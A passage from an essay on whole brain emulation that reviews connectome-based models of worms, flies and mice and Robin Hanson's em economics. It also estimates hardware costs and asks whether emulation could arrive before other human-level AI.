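Two years before Miller's essay, the neurobiologists Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder made a related argument in *From the connectome to brain function* (2013). Marder studies the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Researchers know its wiring, yet neuromodulators can change its rhythm and switch a neuron from one rhythmic circuit to another. The same wiring therefore allows many working circuits, and the neuromodulators present determine which one is active.

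Michael Hendricks, a neuroscientist who studies the roundworm *C. elegans*, used the worm as his example in a 2015 MIT Technology Review article attacking cryonics. He argued that biologists had known the worm's wiring for about thirty years, but that a static map of it lacks most of the information needed to simulate the worm's mind. Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, objected in *Ken Hayworth’s personal response to MIT Technology Review article* that Hendricks was conflating what one cryonics company offers with what serious research could in principle achieve. That distinction matters for cryonics, but it doesn't answer Hendricks's point about the worm, because preservation was never the obstacle to simulating it.

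Alex Gomez-Marin argued in *Promisomics and the Short-Circuiting of Mind* (2021) that bigger brain maps will not explain the mind without a theory to interpret them. This is a stronger objection to using connectomics to understand the brain than to emulation, which aims to copy the brain without fully understanding it. But researchers attempting emulation still need some theory to decide what to measure.

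The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung takes the other side. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, by the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026), quotes his slogan, "I am my connectome." In his book *Connectome* (2012), Seung reasons that memories and personality must depend on something that lasts, and that the wiring persists while patterns of firing come and go. He compares brain activity to the water in a stream and the connectome to the stream bed, which guides the water and is slowly reshaped by it. His connectome includes the strengths of connections, so a map that only counts synapses would not satisfy him either.

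Seung, Bargmann and Marder could all be right, because Seung's claim is about what distinguishes one person from another over a lifetime, while Bargmann and Marder's is about what determines a circuit's behaviour at a given moment. An emulation would have to reproduce both.

### The worm

*C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and John White and colleagues published their wiring in 1986. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom noted that scientists still lacked detailed electrical measurements of these neurons, probably because the cells are so small. Even so, Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate emulation immediately.

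Francesco Randi and colleagues published a direct test of the wiring diagram in 2023. They used light to activate individual neurons in the worm's head and recorded how the others responded, measuring signals between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The results differed from the predictions of models based on anatomy. Experiments on mutant worms showed that part of the difference came from signals that bypass synapses. Some neurons release small proteins called neuropeptides, which can affect other neurons within a second, often where no direct connection exists. The map of measured signals also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the anatomy did.

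This is strong evidence that the wiring alone is not enough, at least in worms. Sandberg and Bostrom had rated volume transmission only "somewhat likely" to be needed. The result doesn't rule out emulation, since modellers can add the missing signals once someone has measured them. But Randi's team had to measure them in living animals, and nobody can do this neuron by neuron across a human brain.

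Working models of the worm remain poor. In the 2010s, the OpenWorm project combined the worm's wiring with models of ion channels and body mechanics. A newer Chinese model, BAAIWorm, links a simulated nervous system and body in a continuous loop and can move towards simulated chemicals. Schons describes the behaviour of both as limited and often inaccurate.

Hendricks's argument would be stronger if many people had tried to build such a model with the right data. OpenWorm lists about 125 contributors after a decade of work, and it had to rely on data from other scientists, with no control over what they collected. The best recordings still cover only about half the worm's neurons.

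### The fly

The fruit fly has produced better results. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) turned the wiring of an adult fly's brain into a model with more than 127,000 neurons. Its neurons are the simple threshold-and-fire kind, with inputs that gradually leak away. Mineault explains that every neuron had the same threshold, time constant and synaptic delay. The strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i was

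w(i,j) = c × A(i,j)

where A(i,j) is the number of synapses between them, with a minus sign if they are inhibitory. The constant c was the same for the whole brain, and Shiu's team chose it by trial and error.

When the team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the activity spread to the motor neurons that extend the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube. The model also predicted which other neurons could trigger feeding, and the team confirmed predictions by activating neurons with light in living flies. It also reproduced a known circuit for grooming the antennae. Miller's argument gives little reason to expect this much from a model so crude.

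Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) instead used machine learning to estimate the missing numbers in a model of 64 types of neuron in the fly's motion-vision pathway. They took the connections from the connectome, then adjusted the properties of the neurons and synapses until the network could detect motion. The model's activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

This method only works if modellers know what a circuit is for, and nobody could specify a suitable training task for much of the human cortex. The roadmap, by contrast, assumes that modellers can copy a circuit without knowing its purpose. Mineault also urges caution because wiring is very similar from one fly to the next and determines much of what the fly's brain does, whereas learning plays a larger part in the mammalian cortex.

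In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. Its video shows a virtual fly walking to food, stopping to groom off imaginary dust, and eating. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account. The team, which includes Shiu, connected his brain model and Lappalainen's visual model to an existing virtual body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes signals from the body to the brain model and back.

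The brain model controls the body through only a few neurons, though a real fly has more than 1,000 that carry commands down from the brain. Two of the model's neurons steer and another sets the walking speed. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, then move the legs. The team chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects the body. It calls the visual signals somewhat "decorative" because they have little influence on what the simulated fly does.

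Many neuroscientists rejected the claim of an upload. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, who said his most important and "unheeded" advice was not to declare a fly uploaded without very good evidence. Robin Hanson, another adviser, reposted the comment. In a longer statement, Hayworth said the main thing researchers lack is a catalogue of the electrical and molecular dynamics of each type of neuron and synapse, which could take decades to complete. He thinks human uploading is many decades and perhaps centuries away. Hayworth has long advocated uploading, which makes his statement a notable concession to Miller.

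Another response, *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, asks whether the model showed the activity of the fly's internal compass. In a real fly, a bump of activity moves around a ring of neurons as the animal turns. Checking for this activity is a better test than watching a video, which shows only outward behaviour. Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* (2026) also calls for agreed success criteria and measures of validity.

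An experiment released two weeks after Eon's announcement shows that realistic movement can be misleading. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that researchers used a neural network based on a worm's connectome to control a digital fly's body. They used deep learning, which can compensate for a mismatch between brain and body. Eon's design differs but also relies on trained controllers for walking, so its fly's realistic gait is little evidence that the brain model is right.

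A new connectome of the male fly includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which could let modellers replace some of those controllers. The map inspired many online demonstrations in 2026, including one of a fly brain playing the video game Beat Saber. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could examine did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber demonstration said it was overtrained on a single track and did not work on others.

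### The mouse

No wiring diagram of a whole mouse brain exists, so researchers have modelled parts of it. In 2020, Billeh and colleagues modelled about 52,000 neurons of the visual cortex. They inferred the connections from several sets of measurements and tuned the model until its firing matched recordings from living mice.

MICrONS, the project that mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, has since provided wiring and activity data from the same animal. Before slicing the tissue, researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons for roughly two hours, at 6 to 10 frames a second. The project's 2025 papers showed that neurons with similar responses to images are more likely to connect. Modellers can check a simulated cortex against this statistical tendency, but they can't use it to determine the strength of a particular synapse.

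Schons hopes that machine learning could find more precise rules, much as a speech-recognition program learns from recordings paired with transcripts. He wonders whether a prototype would take 100, 1,000 or 10,000 "cubic-millimetre-hours" of recordings, paired with wiring and molecular labels from the same tissue. MICrONS supplied about two cubic-millimetre-hours, at a far lower frame rate than the 200 images a second he wants. If researchers recorded each cubic millimetre for ten hours, the total cost would be $5 million to $5 billion, based on his projection of $0.5 million to $5 million per cubic millimetre. He warns that the approach might fail entirely.

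In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025), Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied how much neural recording a model needs. They used one artificial network, the "teacher", to stand in for a brain, and trained a second, the "student", to reproduce its activity. The student had the same connection strengths as the teacher but different settings for its individual neurons. With only the wiring to constrain it, the student's activity could often be quite different from the teacher's. Adding recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons could make the student match the unrecorded neurons as well.

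This is encouraging, since researchers can record only 1 to 2% of a mouse's neurons at once. But the student began with exact connection strengths, which no brain scan yet provides. In a living person, researchers can record individual neurons only through implants, usually a few hundred at a time.

### Learning and the roadmap's test

The connection strengths in the fly models described here don't change while the models run, so the models can respond to sugar or dust but cannot learn from either. Eon Systems acknowledges that its fly largely lacks plasticity and learning. The successes with feeding and grooming show that crude connection strengths can reproduce some innate behaviour, which nearly all flies share. They don't test Miller's claim about learning or show that a scan can recover what one animal has learned.

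Sandberg and Bostrom proposed an experiment to test whether an emulation preserves what an individual animal has learned. Researchers would train an invertebrate, such as a snail or an insect, scan its brain, build an emulation and check whether it showed the trained response. Average values for the species could not produce this result, because untrained animals don't have the response. The researchers would also need to scan untrained animals to check that their emulations lacked it.

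No group has reported running this test. A model like Shiu's would probably fail it. When a fly learns to avoid a smell, dopamine weakens certain synapses in its brain, and a model that only counts synapses will treat a weakened synapse as unchanged if it is still there.

Cost is another obstacle. Schons gives a figure of $214 per neuron for the fly, which comes to about $30 million to map one brain, and the experiment would require several brains. Worms can also learn to associate smells with experiences, and they would be much cheaper to scan.

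Sandberg and Bostrom expected "relatively business-as-usual development" of brain models and computers. Computers have advanced faster than the collection of brain data, and in their survey, Zanichelli and colleagues now describe the models as "severely data-constrained". Recordings of activity and wiring from the same animal are very rare, and the wiring data often lack the molecular labels a model needs. Several models often fit equally well when they are based on observations alone, so Zanichelli and colleagues call for experiments that switch particular neurons on or off and measure what happens.

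Without such data, a faster computer would shorten the running time of the largest human brain model but not make it more accurate. Jianfeng Feng, a mathematician at Fudan University in China, led a team that simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,012 graphics processors, using an MRI scan of his own brain as a guide to the wiring. The model took about ten hours to simulate five minutes, and its predicted brain scans correlated only moderately with Feng's real ones.

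## Would emulations come before other human-level AI?

Emulation could take a century and still come first if every other kind of human-level AI took longer. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) argued that emulation was quite likely to come first. He compared it to porting a program to a new kind of computer. A programmer who knows the program's language can port it without understanding how it works. Similarly, engineers who could model each small unit of a brain, and identify its state and connections, could run the whole brain without knowing what makes it intelligent.

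Designing intelligence from scratch does require that knowledge. After nine years of AI research, Hanson suspected this was one of the hardest design tasks people face. Computers might therefore match the brain's power long before anyone could program them to match its abilities, and in the meantime someone might learn to copy a brain.

Hanson worked out the consequences in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, where "ems" are people running as emulations. On the book's website, he predicts cheap ems "within perhaps a century". In a talk with the same title, he put AI built by gradually improving software two to four centuries away. He had asked researchers with at least 20 years in the field how much of the distance to human-level ability they had covered in that time. They typically answered 5 to 10%, with no sign of acceleration, and at that rate the whole distance takes 200 to 400 years.

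The poll was informal, and the researchers could not know how far they had to go. Sandberg and Bostrom also wrote in the roadmap that AI, unlike emulation, had no clear measure of its distance from success. Hanson had another reason to expect slow progress. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he describes intelligence as a large collection of tools, none of them fully general, so engineers would have to build many of them if he is right.

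### Are brain cells simpler than brains?

In *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, Hanson argues that which comes first depends on whether brains or brain cells are easier to model. Ordinary AI needs a substitute for everything useful that a brain does, while emulation needs one only for what each brain cell does. Emulation also needs scans and computers, but simpler cells would make both easier to provide. He bets that cells are easier to model, because the cells that first process sights and sounds seem to do fairly simple things for the brain, as most cells in other organs do for the body.

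The writer Tim Lee objected that a computer can be emulated only because its designers specified which details matter. Since nobody wrote a specification for the brain, Lee argued, any model will leave something out, and he expected the small errors to grow, as they do in weather forecasts.

Hanson replied in *Signal Mappers Decouple* that the brain, unlike the weather, evolved to process signals. A signal processor works only if it keeps its signals largely separate from everything else inside it, so a modeller can ignore most of the physics. This is an argument for scale separation, the roadmap's most important assumption. Hanson also shares its assumptions that scientists can model the brain's parts and need not understand the whole. He further assumes that other AI will be slow to develop, but the roadmap's plan does not depend on this.

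Hanson's evidence is weaker than his argument. He points to the 200,000 people who then had artificial ears, but those devices send signals to a living brain that can learn to interpret them. An emulation would have no original brain to compensate for faulty parts. He also argues that people on moderate doses of drugs can still do most jobs, so an emulation in that condition would be economically useful. But drugs wear off, whereas an error in how synapses change would keep altering the emulation as it learned. In 1994 Hanson himself expected that models that were not quite good enough, for example in how hormones regulate emotion, would go mad or attempt suicide.

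The fly models support Hanson's view, since their crude neurons reproduced some real behaviour. But even a short equation for a cell helps little if nobody can determine the equation's constants from a dead brain.

### Copies and wages

Most of Hanson's scenario follows from the ability to copy an em like any other software. He imagines an em who works as a contract lawyer. A copy of her could start work at once, with no childhood or law school to pay for, and a lender could buy its hardware in return for part of its wages. If she is willing to make any copy whose life would be worth living, she will keep making copies until lawyers' wages fall to the lowest level that allows such a life. A few ems like her would be enough to lower wages across the profession.

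Hanson expected total wealth to rise even as wages fell, so people who owned shares or property could lose their jobs and still become richer. On the book's website, he suggests that the world economy might double every few weeks. Ems on faster hardware would think faster and could experience years within days of ordinary time.

All of this requires cheap hardware. In a 1994 illustration, Hanson assumed that an em needed 10¹⁵ instructions per second and 10¹⁵ bits of memory, or 125 terabytes. That speed is close to the roadmap's figure for level 3, which is below the levels the Oxford workshop favoured. The memory is an eightieth of the roadmap's figure for level 5.

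### What one em would cost

The 2026 essay on emulation and the AI transition estimates that running one em in real time would currently take 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Memory is the limiting factor, because even an event-driven program has to store the state of every synapse. The brain's 170 trillion synapses take up more than 5,000 terabytes at 32 bytes each, including the variables for learning. Storing some of the values less precisely would reduce this to about 3,500 terabytes.

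An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, and dividing the memory by that figure gives more chips than the essay does.

| Treatment of weak synapses | Memory (terabytes) | H100s in the essay | H100s by division | Cost per hour at $2 a chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete most | 1,000 | 10,000 | 12,500 | $25,000 |
| Delete some | 2,000 | 20,000 | 25,000 | $50,000 |
| Keep all | 3,500 | 40,000 | 43,750 | $87,500 |

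The two lower estimates depend on deleting synapses. Nobody has shown that this is safe in a detailed brain model, and it might remove some of what the person had learned. The essay's author also acknowledges that the learning variables may need full precision, which would raise the total to about 4,500 terabytes, or 56,000 chips.

In the middle case, an em would cost $50,000 an hour, about 250 times the essay's figure of $200 for the senior professional it replaced. No lender would pay for a second copy, and wages would not change. The essay forecasts that the world's AI chips will equal 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, enough to run only 1,600 ems even if they did nothing else.

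Running the em faster would lower the cost of its work a little, because it would need no more memory. At five times human speed, an hour of its work would cost $10,000, but the chips would have to run at over 90% of their peak computing speed, which is very hard to achieve in practice. The essay calls ten times human speed unlikely, because all the chips must synchronise 10,000 times per second of brain time.

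If hardware became a thousand times cheaper, an em would cost $50 an hour. An em lawyer could charge $200 and keep a large surplus, so lenders would pay for more copies until competition pushed the rate down towards $50. If the cost later fell to $5, wages would fall towards $5 too. A thousandfold drop would take about 11 years on one of the roadmap's two price trends and about 19 on the other. However, those trends are for processing speed, and this em's cost depends mainly on memory.

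### If the sceptics are right

If Miller is right that emulation will take centuries, ems could still transform the economy when they arrive. Hanson argued in 1994 that a delay would make the change more sudden, because computers would be cheaper by then. The first few ems could immediately run fast and fill most jobs with their copies. But a delay of centuries would also give other kinds of AI more time to arrive first.

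If emulation needs a deeper level of detail, ems would require far more hardware. The roadmap's level 6, which adds the chemistry inside each compartment, calls for a million terabytes and 10²⁵ FLOPS. Storing one em would take the memory of 12.5 million H100s, so the world's stock could hold three. Each would run about 12,000 times slower than a person, taking more than three hours to think for one second. Hardware would have to improve enormously before such an em could compete for any job.

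The first human emulations may also be generic. Schons expects this because modellers will have to combine data from many brains. Someone would have to teach a generic em specialist knowledge such as contract law. Hanson had already considered trades in which no em had experience, and thought investors would pay to train one em and recover the cost from its copies, much as software companies do. This works only if the em can learn, which a fixed-weight model could not. The essay's author also doubts that such a model's behaviour would stay plausible for more than seconds or minutes.

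### Brain-inspired AI and safety

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that engineers might learn some of the brain's methods before they could copy a whole brain, and use those methods to build a different kind of AI. Hanson's porting argument leaves out this possibility. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, treats it as a third route, between AI built from the ground up and emulation. Research meant to speed up emulation could therefore produce brain-inspired AI first.

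So far, AI has advanced with little help from neuroscience. According to the essay, neuroscience directly shaped the original neural network of 1958 and the image-recognition networks of 1989, but not the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Bostrom's warning could still prove right if current methods stall and researchers find the missing idea by studying the brain.

Bostrom cared about the order partly for safety reasons. An emulation would probably start with human motives, and people have long experience of how humans behave. A brain-inspired AI might use the brain's mechanisms without having its motives, and Bostrom thought it could be more dangerous than either an emulation or an AI not modeled on the brain. He also pointed out that if emulations came first, humanity would still face a second dangerous transition when other AI arrived, though emulations might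 help with it.

Emulations that start with human motives also might not keep them. In Hanson's scenario, the ems who spread are those most willing to copy themselves and work for very little, so a few unusual people's values could soon dominate. The essay's author adds that researchers can inspect and test a language model far more thoroughly than a person, and that an inaccurate emulation might be "effectively drunk or insane". Schons took up emulation mainly because he hoped it would make advanced AI safer, but he is now less confident that it would, given how fast AI is developing.

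I find the safety case for emulation weak unless someone can first show that an emulation keeps the original person's character as it learns.

### The order as it looks in 2026

As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and has solved some well-known open problems in mathematics. The largest brain model is still the Fudan simulation of 86 billion neurons, which cannot do any job. Schons notes that it gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

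This is very hard to reconcile with progress of 5 to 10% every 20 years. Hanson's premise that other AI would progress slowly has held up much worse than his premise that brain cells are simple.

In Info-Tech Research Group's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, recorded about ten years after his book, he still sees "a substantial chance" that ems will be the first human-level AI. He also says he has come to fear, and perhaps expect, that the world of his book will arrive later than he had hoped. He offers "at least a 1% chance" as a minimum that would justify writing the book. In an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast whose notes mention human-level AI "in the next 60-90 years", he also discussed a pause in innovation lasting several centuries, which would delay every kind of AI.

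People working on emulation mostly give dates later than those now expected for human-level AI. Schons's optimistic estimate is a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s, for tens of billions. He says the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years, and both dates assume that researchers first succeed with a much smaller brain, such as a fly's. The neuroscientists surveyed in 2024 gave a median date of 2125 for a human emulation. The essay's author expects human-level AI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10.

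### How long after human-level AI?

The roadmap recognised that AI could bring these dates forward, but also noted that human-level AI would remove some of the reasons for emulation. Schons doubts that AI would speed up the whole process much. Brain emulation involves dozens of interdependent steps, many of them physical work on tissue that takes a fixed amount of time.

The essay estimates that if human-level AI arrived tomorrow, a human emulation would take about six months at best, and more realistically over a year. AI could take over the proofreading and choose better experiments, but it could not speed up the biology. Neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature before researchers can use them to study how synapses change. Researchers would then need to test the process on mice, because scanning destroys the brain and they could not go back to record a molecule they had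 missed. The human scan would take a year with 16,000 microscopes, or three months with 64,000.

I think this is much too optimistic. The figure of 16,000 microscopes depends on engineers being able to combine the speed of one existing system with the sharpness of another. At the sharper system's current speed, a one-year scan would take about 900,000 microscopes. Factories make only a few hundred of these kinds of research microscopes a year.

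The number is also based on a single round of staining, which labels four to six kinds of molecule. If a scan needed to label a hundred kinds, it would take 20 rounds at five per round, and finishing in a year would require 320,000 of the faster microscopes.

Testing could take longer still, because some errors in learning would show up only after months or years, and researchers would have to wait for the living animals used as a comparison. The estimate also assumes that AI well beyond human level would remove most of the other delays. But the essay's author admits not looking very hard for better scanning methods that such an AI might invent, so less than a year may also be possible.

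By then, ems would have little economic purpose. The essay estimates that the 20,000 chips in its central case could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model instead of one em. Emulation would still matter for brain research and for people who hope to survive as software.

A moratorium on other AI could still let emulation come first. The essay's author gives about a 1% chance that the world will agree to one and also have an important use for ems. But the one-year estimate depends on help from AI that a moratorium might prevent. Without that help, the moratorium would have to last until human researchers achieved emulation themselves, which would take more than 20 years by Schons's dates.
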